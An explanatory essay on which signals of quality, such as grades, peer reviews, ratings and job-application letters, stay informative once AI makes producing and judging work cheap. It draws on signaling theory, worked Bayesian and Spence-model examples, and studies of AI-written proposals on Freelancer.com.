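# Which Signals of Quality Stay Credible When AI Makes Assessments Nearly Free

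## What does an approval, a grade or a review tell anyone?

An approval, a grade, a review or a certificate is a verdict on quality that lets people act without checking for themselves. An employer reads a degree certificate instead of examining the applicant in chemistry. A shopper looks at a kettle's star rating, and a scientist from another field assumes that a competent reviewer has checked a published paper. These verdicts are informative only if good things earn them more often than bad things do. Large language models, the AI systems that write text and code on request, now produce both the work and the verdicts on it for cents. Whether the verdicts stay informative depends partly on arithmetic and partly on who has a reason to mislead whom. Economists worked out much of both long before AI.

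Buyers need verdicts because sellers usually know more than they do. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how badly a market can work without verdicts. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only for average quality. At that price, owners of good cars keep them, so the average quality falls, and then the price falls too. In his numerical example, no car sells at any price, although some buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner.

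In economics, a signal is broadly anything observable that people use to judge a quality they cannot see directly, such as a cover letter, a diploma or a tidy shop window. An assessment is a signal that gives a verdict on the quality of someone or something, like a grade or a rating. In *Job Market Signaling*, the founding paper of signaling theory, Spence (1973) used the term more narrowly for attributes that a person can change, like education, and called those beyond a person's control, like age, indices. AI mostly affects signals in Spence's sense, because it changes how much money and effort people need to alter them.

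A signal is informative to the extent that it shifts a reasonable reader's belief about quality. The shift depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a good candidate gets the signal than a bad one. If good restaurants win a plaque four times as often as bad ones, the ratio is 4. If both win it equally often, the ratio is 1 and a diner learns nothing from the plaque. Doctors use the same ratio to interpret diagnostic tests. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that the ratio for a positive result ranges from 1, when the result has no diagnostic value, to infinity, when it settles the matter.

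### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, turns a likelihood ratio into the probability that something is good. Suppose 300 of a shop's 1,000 products are good, and a tester approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The tester then approves 240 good products and 140 bad ones, so an approved product has a 240/380, or 63%, chance of being good. Odds give the same answer more quickly: the odds that a product is good start at 3 to 7, and approval multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of 4, giving 12 to 7, or 63%.

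Now suppose AI helps every maker present a product so well that 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones win approval. The approved products then include 285 good ones and 630 bad ones. An approved product now has a 31% chance of being good, compared with 30% for any product before the shopper sees a badge. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 4 to about 1.06. A shopper who trusts the badge as before, because it looks the same, expects 37 bad products in every hundred approved and gets 69.

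The tester now approves 915 products in a thousand, up from 380. The increase is visible on the full list but not on a single box on a shelf. A refusal is still somewhat informative. A refused product now has an 18% chance of being good, up from 10% before AI but well below the 30% for all products. However, the tester now refuses only 85 products in the thousand, so shoppers seldom have a refusal to go on.

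An approval can lose value even when the judge is as accurate as before. If a tester still approves 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones, but AI triples the number of bad products on offer, the likelihood ratio is still 4. However, the approved products now include 240 good ones and 420 bad ones, so the chance that an approved product is good falls to 36%. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, a mathematical model of scientific journals and other certifiers, define the credibility of an endorsement as the share of endorsed items that are genuine. That share depends on what is submitted as well as on the judge's accuracy, and they cite a rise of about 42% in submissions to the journal *Organization Science* after the release of ChatGPT.

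In real markets, the 80 and the 20 aren't known, so someone has to estimate how informative a signal is by comparing it with how people or products perform afterwards. *Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) did this for medals on Kaggle, a platform for data-prediction contests, using 444,698 participations between 2010 and 2026. Medals predicted performance almost entirely in their first year, and fresh medals kept most of their predictive power as generative AI arrived. The predictive power of medals from one of Kaggle's two contest formats did collapse, but about half of the collapse happened because Kaggle had been phasing out the format and its medals had grown old.

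### Reasons to believe a signal

The tester in the shop has no motive to deceive, but most signals come from people who want the job, the sale or the publication, and who would send a flattering signal whether or not it was true. So a reader needs some reason to think the bad candidates did not send the same signal.

Spence's explanation was a difference in cost, which for him included time and mental strain as well as money. An employer can see a degree but not ability. If study comes more easily to able people, there may be an amount of it that is worthwhile for them and not for the rest, and the degree then sorts applicants even if the courses teach nothing of use on the job. Economists call this a costly signal, but expense alone is not enough. Spence showed that a market can settle on a requirement that everyone bears the cost of meeting and from which employers learn nothing about anyone.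 Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* borrows the same condition from evolutionary biology: a signal survives only if it costs fakers more than it costs the honest. AI threatens this condition most directly. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) adds that the condition need not always fail, because a tool that helps experts more than novices can widen the gap between them.

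A claim is also easier to believe from someone who will lose something if it proves false. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, which leave the risk of a bad product with the seller, and to brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. This potential loss is the endorser's stake. Unlike earning a degree, putting up a stake may take nothing from an honest sender, because the loss comes only after a lie is discovered. Spence opened his essay by applying this point to himself, noting that readers who expect to meet an author again have some reason to trust his summary of what is coming. Most job applicants appear too rarely to build that kind of reputation, so he relied on signaling costs instead.

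Some claims need no trust, because the receiver can test them. A locksmith who says she can open a door can be asked to open it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) traces the theory of such cases to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot falsify it. A seller with a clean inspection report then has every reason to show it, so a buyer may reasonably wonder about a seller who doesn't. Kaggle's medals are partly backed by this kind of test, because the platform scores entries against answers it hides from contestants. A high score proves that the predictions were good but not how much of the work the contestant did, so assessing a person's own skill requires supervision as well as checking.

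Limiting the number of endorsements can also make each one more credible. A teacher who can nominate only one pupil for a prize gives up the chance to nominate anyone else, while a teacher who can write any number of glowing references gives up nothing by praising a weak pupil. But a limit helps only if the endorser can tell which candidates deserve approval and cares enough to try. If the shop capped approvals at the old figure of 380 but drew them by lot from the 915 products that now pass, about 31% of the approved products would be good, the same as now.

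A message with none of these supports, one that is free to send and that nobody can check, is cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job candidate whose ability the Rayco Corporation cannot observe. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally is happiest in the job that suits her ability, she tells Rayco the truth and Rayco believes her, since a lie would only land her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim to be able even if she were not, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

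Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case between these two, where the interests of sender and receiver overlap but do not coincide. The sender can then be honest in broad terms, as when a reference amounts to "strong", "fair" or "weak", and the receiver reads nothing finer into the message. A sender who wants to exaggerate a little is deterred because moving up a category would exaggerate too much. The closer the two sides' interests, the more information such messages can convey.

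AI doesn't make the first Sally less credible. A friend's advice about a restaurant was always free, and people believe it because the friend doesn't want them to eat badly. AI weakens messages that used to take effort. A tailored cover letter once required time and a grasp of what the job involved, so it worked as a modest costly signal. Once a letter requires neither, its writer is in the second Sally's position, claiming high ability because she wants the job.

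### Cheap work and cheap judging

AI has made it easy to produce both the work that people judge, such as letters, papers, code and exam answers, and the judgments themselves, such as reviews, grades and audits. Arguments about AI's effects often conflate the two.

When AI makes work easy to produce, an honest, careful judge can still go wrong, because the work no longer shows what it used to. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) gives several examples. In a field experiment at a UK university, examiners missed 94% of AI-written exam answers, which scored half a grade boundary above those of real students. When a survey in eight countries played people unlabeled songs, only 3% could pick out the ones AI had made. The fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had to stop taking submissions for a while in 2023 because it was receiving so many machine-written stories. The paper's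 larger point is that early-career work, such as a problem set or a first article, builds skill as well as demonstrating it. AI can produce the work without the student learning the skill, so a student who hands in an AI-written answer may end up with less skill as well as a misleading grade.

The cost of producing a verdict has fallen just as far. *PeerReveal* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-written peer reviews (experts' assessments of scientific papers), puts the cost of generating or rewriting 3,620 of them at about $600, or 17 cents each. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) warns that AI may also make fake customer reviews far cheaper, more varied and harder to detect. Fake reviews do damage more directly than cheap work does, because a seller who can produce a hundred glowing reviews does not need a product that would impress a reviewer. In the worked example, the bad products'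 chance of approval would climb from 20% towards 90% without any tester being involved.

The same fall in price helps anyone who wants to check honestly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had an AI system review all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference, in less than a day and for under a dollar each. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that authors and committee members who answered a survey rated these reviews better than human ones at finding technical errors, but somewhat more likely to contain technical errors themselves. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark that plants errors in real papers, puts the cost of other systems run through paid online services at $0.34 to $2.41 per paper. If tools like these let the shop's tester approve 95% of good products and only 5%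 of bad ones, an approved product would have an 89% chance of being good, compared with 63% before AI.

Cheap checking also makes second opinions affordable, but a second opinion adds less the more its errors overlap with the first's. Two testers who each have a likelihood ratio of 4, and who err independently, have a combined ratio of 16, so a product that both approve is good with probability 87%. Two runs of one model that make the same errors count as a single tester, and the second approval leaves the probability at 63%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that the cost of producing measurable work will fall towards zero while human time to verify it stays scarce. It argues that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the two have overlapping blind spots. The amount of overlap has to be measured, and it surely differs from task to task.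 Part of Bichler and Gopal's algebra comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, so readers need not rely on a human or AI reviewer to catch errors in that part.

Bichler and Gopal similarly distinguish technical validation from endorsement. Technical validation checks whether a paper meets a stated standard, such as whether its code runs or its results reproduce, and AI increasingly does this work. Endorsement, the judgment that a result is original and matters, remains scarce in their model. A journal's endorsement is distinctive because its criteria belong to a scholarly community and named, or at least answerable, people stand behind each decision. Bichler and Gopal do not assume that people judge importance better than machines do.

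The credibility of a cheap AI review therefore depends heavily on who ordered it. An editor who runs one knows which paper and instructions the AI was given, and has no reason to want a flattering result. A reader who receives a favourable review from the paper's author doesn't know what the AI was given. The author may have asked for honest criticism, asked for praise, or requested twenty reviews and kept the most favourable, which would cost $3.40 at 17 cents a review.

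## When does cheaper production destroy a signal, and when does it survive?

A cover letter that takes a minute to write can still be informative. In Spence's model, a signal sorts candidates because it is harder for bad candidates to produce than for good ones. A tool that makes the signal easier for everyone to produce may leave that difference in place. A small example shows when it does.

### The model in numbers

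Suppose some candidates are good and others bad, and an employer cannot tell them apart. Being treated as good is worth 10 to any candidate. Candidates can produce polished work, which the employer values only as evidence of who is good. Each unit costs a bad candidate 2 and a good candidate 1. The employer sets a requirement of q units and treats everyone who meets it as good and everyone else as bad. Falling short of q earns nothing and exceeding it earns nothing extra, so each candidate produces either q units or none.

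A bad candidate who meets the requirement pays 2q to gain 10, which stops being worthwhile once q reaches 5. A good candidate pays only q, and so will meet any requirement up to 10. For any q from 5 to 10, therefore, good candidates meet the requirement and bad ones don't, and the employer's experience with new hires confirms the rule that selected them. Spence called such self-confirming beliefs an equilibrium and pointed out that there is a range of them. A higher q within the range sorts candidates no better and only costs the good ones more. Economists since then have mostly concentrated on the lowest q, here 5, because no bad candidate could profit from showing slightly more than 5 units, so a good candidate who does should convince a sensible employer.

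If the unit costs are c_B for bad candidates and c_G for good ones, the cheapest separating requirement is 10/c_B, and a good candidate's bill is

bill = c_G × (10/c_B) = 10 × (c_G/c_B).

The general level of costs has dropped out, leaving only the cost ratio, c_G/c_B. The table applies the formula to four pairs of costs.

| Situation | Unit cost, bad | Unit cost, good | Lowest requirement that deters the bad | Good candidate's bill | Highest requirement the good will meet |
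|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Everyone's cost falls by 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 100 |
| AI helps the bad more | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 25 |
| AI makes costs equal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25 | 10 | 25 |

When everyone's cost falls by 90%, good candidates produce ten times as much work at the same total cost, and the employer learns the same thing as before. When AI helps bad candidates more, the employer can still identify the good ones, but they must now produce 20 units at a cost of 8, so they keep 2 of the 10 they gain, down from 5. When good and bad candidates have the same costs, bad candidates will match anything good ones are willing to do, and the signal is worthless.

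This assumes that the employer raises the requirement. If the employer still asks for 5 units after AI arrives, bad candidates can supply them for 2.5. Everyone then qualifies, and the likelihood ratio drops to 1, even though a requirement of 20 would still separate good candidates from bad ones. Employers in Spence's model correct such mistakes as their hires disappoint them, but the model does not specify how long that takes.

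### Ceilings, gaps and a common price

Many signals cannot inflate because they have a maximum. An exam has a top mark, a product can have only five stars, and a one-page letter can be only so good. Suppose that quality in the example cannot exceed 10 units. With AI, a bad candidate can reach that maximum for 5, so no feasible requirement keeps bad candidates out.

The signal then loses its information gradually. If 30% of candidates are good, bad candidates imitate them until half of those at the ceiling are bad. Reaching the ceiling is then worth 5, which equals its cost to a bad candidate, so additional imitators would gain nothing. The employer still learns something, because a candidate at the ceiling has a 50% chance of being good rather than 30%. But if AI improves until a bad candidate can reach the ceiling for less than 3, every bad candidate will do so, because even an average reputation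 is worth 3. The result is pooling, in which everyone sends the same signal and the employer's estimate returns to 30%.

Spence noticed a related problem with signals that are available only in fixed amounts. In his example, the workable requirements lie between one and two units of education. If colleges sell only one unit or three, one unit is too little to keep less able people out and three are too expensive for able people, so nobody can use education to stand out. AI makes this more likely by narrowing the range. In the table, the highest workable requirement was twice the lowest before AI, but it is only a quarter higher with costs of 0.5 and 0.4.

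When people buy a signal instead of making it, the cost ratio tends to move towards 1, because everyone pays the same price. Cetemen and Ozdenoren model this for early careers. Workers can buy AI output at a market price and submit it as their own, and employers cannot tell the difference. Less able workers buy it, which raises the standard that abler workers must meet to distinguish themselves. Unless AI is very cheap, the ablest workers buy nothing and work harder than they did before. As the price approaches zero, the ablest also stop working. In the separating outcome, where employers can still rank workers by ability, everyone then ends up with roughly the career pay of the least able worker.

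Good candidates can be worse off with a signal that still works perfectly than with no signal at all. If nobody signalled, the employer would treat everyone as average, which would be worth 3 to each candidate when 30% are good. Before AI, a good candidate kept 5 by signalling, but with AI they keep only 2. No good candidate can stop signalling alone, because the employer would take them for a bad one. Spence showed that good candidates can gain from signalling only if the share of bad candidates exceeds the cost ratio. In the example, 70% of candidates are bad, and AI has raised that threshold from 50% to 80%.

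How much of this is waste depends on how useful the work is. Twenty units of cover letter are no more useful to an employer than five, but twenty units of working software may be. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, workers never gain from access to AI in the separating outcome if their output is useless, as with coursework. If the output has any value, cheap enough AI leaves workers and society better off than without it.

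### When bad candidates adopt AI first

So far each candidate has faced a constant cost per unit. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, studies candidates who can choose between working by hand and paying for AI. A subscriber pays a membership fee and a price per unit of use, and still has to edit the result. The employer sees the finished letter but not whether the candidate subscribed or how they wrote it.

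In one of Vaccari's illustrations, each unit of quality made by hand costs a bad candidate 4 and a good one 3. Using AI requires a fixed fee of 2 and lowers the cost per unit, including editing, to 2 for a bad candidate and 1.5 for a good one. A bad candidate saves 2 per unit and recovers the fee at a quality of 1, while a good candidate saves 1.5 per unit and recovers it at 1.33. Between those two levels, only bad candidates use AI, so further improvement costs them 2 per unit and good candidates 3. This reverses Spence's condition over that range, although good candidates still have lower total costs at every level of quality.

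Suppose again that recognition as good is worth 10, and that 90% of candidates are good. Everyone can then settle on a quality of 1, with bad candidates using AI and good ones writing by hand. The employer cannot tell them apart and treats each as average, which is worth 9, so a good candidate nets 9 − 3 = 6 after the cost of writing by hand. Raising quality to 1.2 would not identify a candidate as good, because a bad one could take the same step at lower cost. Good candidates regain their cost advantage only at a quality of 2. Going beyond that costs at least 5 in total and leaves a net gain of at most 5, so they stay at 1. Under a constant cost ratio, they could have distinguished themselves by raising quality slightly.

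If fewer than 80% of candidates are good, being recognized as good is valuable enough that good candidates set themselves apart from the rest. With AI, they do so by producing a quality of 4 at a cost of 8, compared with a quality of 2.5 at a cost of 7.5 without AI.

The AI provider has an interest in which of these outcomes occurs, because its customers are the bad candidates, who save the most effort, when candidates pool and the good ones when they separate. Pooling requires that extra quality made with AI costs a bad candidate no more than the same quality made by hand costs a good one. If computing is too expensive for that, the provider can sell usage below cost and recover the loss through the membership fee. In one of Vaccari's examples, a profit-maximising provider charges nothing for usage even though computing costs it more than a good candidate's manual labour.

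Competition between AI providers can make the signal informative again. When two or more providers offer the same tool, they can settle on charging no fee and pricing usage at cost. AI is then available on the same terms at every level of quality, so there is no longer a range in which bad candidates can improve more cheaply than good ones, and the signal tells the two groups apart. But providers who sell at cost earn nothing to cover development costs. A second firm that foresees this may stay out of the market, leaving a single provider free to sell to good and bad candidates who look the same.

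AI can leave candidates worse off even when signals still fully separate the good from the bad. Vaccari compares signalling with and without AI when being recognised as good is worth 1, 80% of candidates are good, and each candidate can also take a short supervised trial, which AI cannot do for them. The employer identifies every candidate correctly both with and without AI. AI cuts the effort and computing a good candidate needs per unit of written work by about an eighth, from 8 to about 7. But it also makes imitation easier, so good candidates must raise the quality of their written work by a quarter to stand out. Signalling therefore uses more effort and computing overall, 0.392 per candidate against 0.359 without AI. The AI provider makes a profit, and candidates are worse off.

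The provider can even profit from making its tool more useful to bad candidates who don't buy it. When the signal separates good candidates from bad ones, the bad ones buy no AI. But a tool that would help them more makes imitation a greater threat, so good candidates must buy more AI to stay ahead. Competition can also increase the resources candidates use. In another of Vaccari's examples, where computing costs almost nothing, candidates use 0.358 in resources each when providers compete, against 0.008 under a monopoly. The monopolist's high price deters imitators, and the money goes to the provider instead of being used up. Competition removes that deterrent, so real effort has to replace it.

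These are theoretical possibilities. Vaccari chose the numbers to demonstrate that they can occur, and the model assumes that the written work has no value in itself. But they show that AI may have harmed the signal even if an employer still hires well.

### Uneven help and noisy signals

Real letters rarely identify anyone with certainty. Cowgill and colleagues use a model in which the employer sees only the total of several things:

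signal = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise.

The employer wants to know each candidate's expertise. The boost is how much AI improves a candidate's letter, which varies from person to person. Noise is luck, such as happening to pick a good anecdote. The employer knows that AI is available but not how much it helped each candidate.

Every candidate gains the same amount from making a letter slightly better, and extra effort gets harder for all of them at the same rate, so they all put in the same amount. The employer can work out that amount and subtract it, so effort doesn't affect what the employer infers about each candidate. Candidates still make the effort, because an employer who expects it would mark down a letter written without it.

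What remains is a statistical question: how closely does the signal track expertise? The answer depends on how much each element varies and on the covariance between expertise and boost, a measure of whether experts gain more from AI than novices do. If V_e, V_b and V_n are the variances of expertise, boost and noise, and C is the covariance, the share of the variation in expertise that the employer still cannot explain after reading the letter is

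1 − (V_e + C)² / [V_e × (V_e + 2C + V_b + V_n)].

Without AI, both V_b and C are zero. The next table sets the other variances to 1.

| Case | Covariance of boost and expertise | Share of expertise left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 0.50 |
| AI gives everyone the same boost | 0 (the boost does not vary) | 0.50 |
| Boost varies, novices gain more | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| Boost varies, unrelated to expertise | 0 | 0.67 |
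| Boost varies, experts gain somewhat more | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Boost varies, experts gain much more | 0.8 | 0.30 |

An equal boost for everyone leaves the signal intact, just as a uniform fall in cost does in Spence's model. A boost that varies independently of expertise adds noise, because the employer cannot tell whether a good letter came from a good candidate or from someone who is good at prompting. AI therefore sharpens the signal only if experts gain enough more than novices to outweigh this noise. Cowgill and colleagues mention an informal demonstration by the science presenter Cleo Abram, in which a trained artist and a novice both made pictures with and without an AI image generator and about 3,000 people rated the results blind. The generator improved the work of both, but the artist, who could ask for particular techniques and refer to art history, gained much more. Text may not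 follow this pattern. When Cowgill and colleagues tested job and investment pitches, access to ChatGPT made evaluators 4–9% less accurate on average.

AI makes letters look alike when novices gain much more from it than experts do, but letters can become more varied and less informative at the same time. In the model, when the boost from AI is unrelated to expertise, the variance of the signal rises from 2 to 3, while the unexplained share rises from 0.50 to 0.67. An employer who sees a wide spread of quality may conclude that the letters still separate people by expertise, when much of the spread comes from differences in skill with AI.

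A more informative signal doesn't have to mean more effort, either. In the best case in the table, with a covariance of 0.8, the employer learns more from the letters than before, even though candidates put less work into them. AI has spread the letters out more, so a given improvement in a letter is weaker evidence than before. The employer therefore gives each extra point of quality a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.50, and candidates respond by working about a fifth less.

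This analysis assumes that the employer wants expertise as it was before AI. Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge that some employers will want people who use AI well. If new staff will work with the same tools, the boost candidates get from AI is part of what the employer wants. If that boost is unrelated to expertise, the same calculation leaves 0.33 of the variation in what the employer wants unexplained, compared with 0.50 before AI. A coding test that candidates take with an AI assistant may therefore predict job performance well even though it measures programming skill poorly.

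A more dispersed boost does more damage. If its variance is 4 instead of 1 and it is still unrelated to expertise, the unexplained share rises from 0.67 to 0.83. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) shows that no selection rule, including a higher threshold or a partly random choice among good letters, can prevent this damage indefinitely. In the paper's model, an employer sees each applicant's credentials and work history and can also ask for a report, such as a take-home assignment. Applicants can inflate the report, and how hard this is depends on their private skill at polishing. As that skill becomes more widely dispersed, the best possible rule, counting the burden on applicants as well as the quality of the hires, gets closer and closer to ignoring the reports and hiring on credentials alone.

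Qian and Yu assume that among applicants with similar credentials, skill at polishing an application is unrelated to hidden quality. For example, a surgeon's skill at improving a CV with AI need not reflect skill at operating. Qian and Yu note evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, a pattern their assumption rules out.

Until the limit is reached, reports retain a little value, and Qian and Yu work out how an employer can use it. The employer hires applicants with strong credentials without a report, and gives some of the remaining applicants a second route, which is to produce a demanding report. If polishing skill has a maximum, the employer can set the requirement so high that meeting it without real quality isn't worthwhile even for the best polishers. The few who succeed have both real quality and polishing skill. As polishing skill varies more among applicants, this route fills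 a smaller share of the jobs, but it captures nearly all the benefit that reports can still provide.

Their model also implies that a signal can stay in use after it stops being informative. An employer who cares only about the quality of the hires has no reason to drop a useless report, because the applicants do the work of producing it. In the extreme case, the effort applicants put into reports can cancel out nearly all the benefit they get from being hired, while the employer hires the same people it would have hired without the reports.

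### Must an honest signal be costly?

In the numerical example, a good candidate's signalling cost is 5 before AI and 8 after it, only because the requirement has to be expensive for weaker candidates. Animals face a similar problem, since a peahen cannot see a peacock's health directly and every peacock gains by looking healthy. Biologists have argued for half a century about whether animals that signal honestly must bear costs like these.

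Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that the peacock's tail is a believable signal because it is a burden, so a male that has survived with it must be vigorous. Many biologists doubted this until Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) gave a game-theoretic model in which females correctly infer a male's quality from the size of his ornament. In the model's equilibrium, ornaments are a burden to every male, but enlarging one burdens a low-quality male more, much as education costs Spence's less able workers more. Grafen presented this as vindicating Zahavi, and the idea that honest signals must be costly became standard.

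Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) objected in *Cost and Conflict in Animal Signals and Human Language* that the cost of lying keeps signals honest, not the cost of an honest signal. Using Grafen's own game, they constructed an equilibrium in which honest males bear no cost but exaggeration still costs more than it gains. Researchers who want to know why a signal is honest should therefore measure what a cheat would lose, not what honest animals lose. Tibbetts and Dale (2004) did something close to this in *A Socially Enforced Signal of Quality in a Paper Wasp*, which studied wasps whose facial markings indicate their quality as fighters. They altered the markings and staged contests, and the winners were much more aggressive towards losers with altered faces than towards unaltered losers.

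Penn and Számadó (2020), in *The Handicap Principle*, go further and argue that Grafen's model never supported Zahavi's original idea. Each male in the model invests as much in his ornament as is worthwhile given his condition, and selection limits that investment, so he does not prove his quality by waste. Penn and Számadó add that honesty can also come from differences in what signallers stand to gain. A job candidate, for example, has reason to be honest about her ability if she is happiest in the job that suits it. They want biologists to abandon Zahavi's principle.

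The critics are right about the logic, because a single honest equilibrium without costs is enough to show that costs are not necessary. Zahavi's intuition is more useful as a description of particular circumstances. After mating, a peahen cannot punish a male that deceived her, so whatever deters weak males has to take effect beforehand, as growing a large tail does. An employer who reads one letter from a stranger and never checks it is in a similar position. With no later consequences for a misleading letter, the effort of writing had to deter weak applicants, and AI has removed much of that effort.

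A signal can be free to produce and still be honest if lies have consequences. In the running example, a bad candidate must expect to lose at least 10 by lying, but a good one need not lose anything. Suppose writing a claim is free, but the employer discovers one false claim in four and the liar then loses 50. The expected loss from lying is 12.5, so bad candidates don't lie, even if AI makes claims easier to write. AI can still do harm by making lies harder to detect. If the employer discovers only one in eight, the expected loss falls to 6.25 and lying becomes worthwhile. Mistaken accusations can also hurt honest candidates. If the employer wrongly punishes one honest candidate in ten, honest candidates lose 5 on average, as much as a good candidate paid for polished work before AI.

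## What happened to job applications once AI could write them?

Job applications are the best-measured case of a signal that took effort becoming easy to produce, mainly because online freelance platforms record each application, how long the applicant spent on it, whom the employer hired and how the employer rated the finished work. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses such records from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and workers answer with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications and about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. The paper compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

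### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert measured how closely each proposal addressed the job by having a language model score it on nine criteria, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five criteria covered whether the applicant had engaged with this particular job, for example by showing that they understood its goal. The other four covered general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. The five job-specific criteria counted double, but all five scored zero if the worker had sent an almost identical proposal elsewhere. On a sample that people also scored, the model differed from a human reader no more than two human readers differed from each other.

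Before ChatGPT, employers paid more for tailored proposals. Among the applications that an employer had probably looked at, raising the tailoring score by one standard deviation (a typical gap between a proposal and the average) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. The proposals' general qualities had no detectable effect. Applicants took only a minute and a half on average to read the post and reply, but those who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, when hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could not see how long applicants had taken, so tailoring served as evidence of the time spent.

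In April 2023, Freelancer.com added a tool that writes a proposal with one click, using the job post and the worker's profile. Employers cannot see who used it. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that workers spent longer on tended to score lower. The table compares the market before ChatGPT with the market from late March 2024, almost a year after the tool was added.

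| | Before ChatGPT | March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation more reputation | $28 | $46 |

Once AI could write proposals, their scores became more spread out, but employers could learn less about workers from the differences. Among 8,185 hires before ChatGPT, workers with more tailored proposals were more likely to earn five stars. Among 1,659 hires in 2024, that link was close to zero, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as before. Time spent on the application still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer that time from the text.

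Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted over a period of months. Before ChatGPT, three more points of tailoring raised an applicant's chance of winning a job by 30–40%. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform launched its tool. In 2024, employers still somewhat favored tailored applications, although tailoring no longer predicted five-star work. They may not have finished adjusting, or tailoring may help clients in ways that star ratings don't measure.

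### A simulated market without signals

Employers with worse information should make worse hires, but the records alone aren't enough to measure how much worse, because AI may also have changed the jobs on offer and what workers can do. Galdin and Silbert therefore fitted a version of Spence's model to the market before ChatGPT, then recalculated the outcome assuming that employers learn nothing from proposals and everything else stays the same.

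In this simulated market, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Applicants can compete only on price, and more able workers tend to need higher pay to accept a job. The average winning bid falls by 5%. Total surplus, the combined gain to workers and employers, falls by only about 1%. Employers get weaker workers but pay them less, so their gains stay about the same. Workers' gains fall by 4%, even though they no longer spend time on proposals.

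The 19% and 14% figures are calculated, and nobody has observed them in a real market. The calculation assumes the signal disappears completely, but employers in 2024 still gave tailoring more than half its former weight. Nobody tested the coders, so the top fifth are the workers whose prices and time spent on proposals imply high ability. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with the coding itself, which might narrow the gap between the workers employers hire and those they pass over.

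### The effect of one writing tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same writing tool using 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Freelancer.com launched the tool on a single day, without notice, and only for workers on its Plus membership plan or above, so the researchers could compare how results changed for workers with and without it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the comparison works only if GPT-4's effects on the two groups had settled by the time the tool launched. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring more simply, by the overlap in distinctive words between a letter and the job post.

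Using the tool raised this overlap by about 1.4 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. That is a large gain, but the estimate is imprecise and the advantage faded after two months. The estimates for job offers were too imprecise to show whether the tool helped. Workers who had previously sent generic letters improved their letters most.

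Tailored letters lost much of their influence after the launch. The extra chance of a callback associated with a given amount of word overlap fell by 51%, and the extra chance of an offer fell by 79%. Workers used the tool for only 17% of letters, but employers could not tell which ones, so workers who tailored letters by hand also benefited less.

The 51% probably overstates the loss somewhat. Overlap scores spread out after the launch, so the same difference in overlap became smaller relative to the typical gap between letters. The choice of unit also matters in Galdin and Silbert's data, where the value employers placed on one point of tailoring fell by 65% but the value of one standard deviation fell by 42%.

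Most workers sent what the tool gave them, and more than three-quarters of AI-written letters went out within a minute of the worker clicking to generate them. When the same worker spent three and a half minutes longer on a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, compared with an average of about 0.6%. Editing may not be the cause, since workers may spend longer on jobs that suit them. Closer tailoring probably doesn't explain the difference, because Galdin and Silbert found that extra time was associated with lower tailoring scores when AI wrote the draft.

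### Work histories instead of letters

As letters became less useful, employers relied more on workers' past jobs, which Freelancer.com summarizes in a review score. Cui and colleagues found that the link between this score and callbacks grew by 5% after the tool's launch, but its link with offers did not change. Galdin and Silbert's figures show a larger shift by 2024, when a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation was worth as much as a $46 price cut, up from $28.

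Some of this may come from the number of applications rather than distrust of letters. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that the number employers considered rose only from about 12 to 17. The platform lists applicants largely in order of reputation, so employers who read only the top of a longer list will favour established workers, whatever those employers think of the letters.

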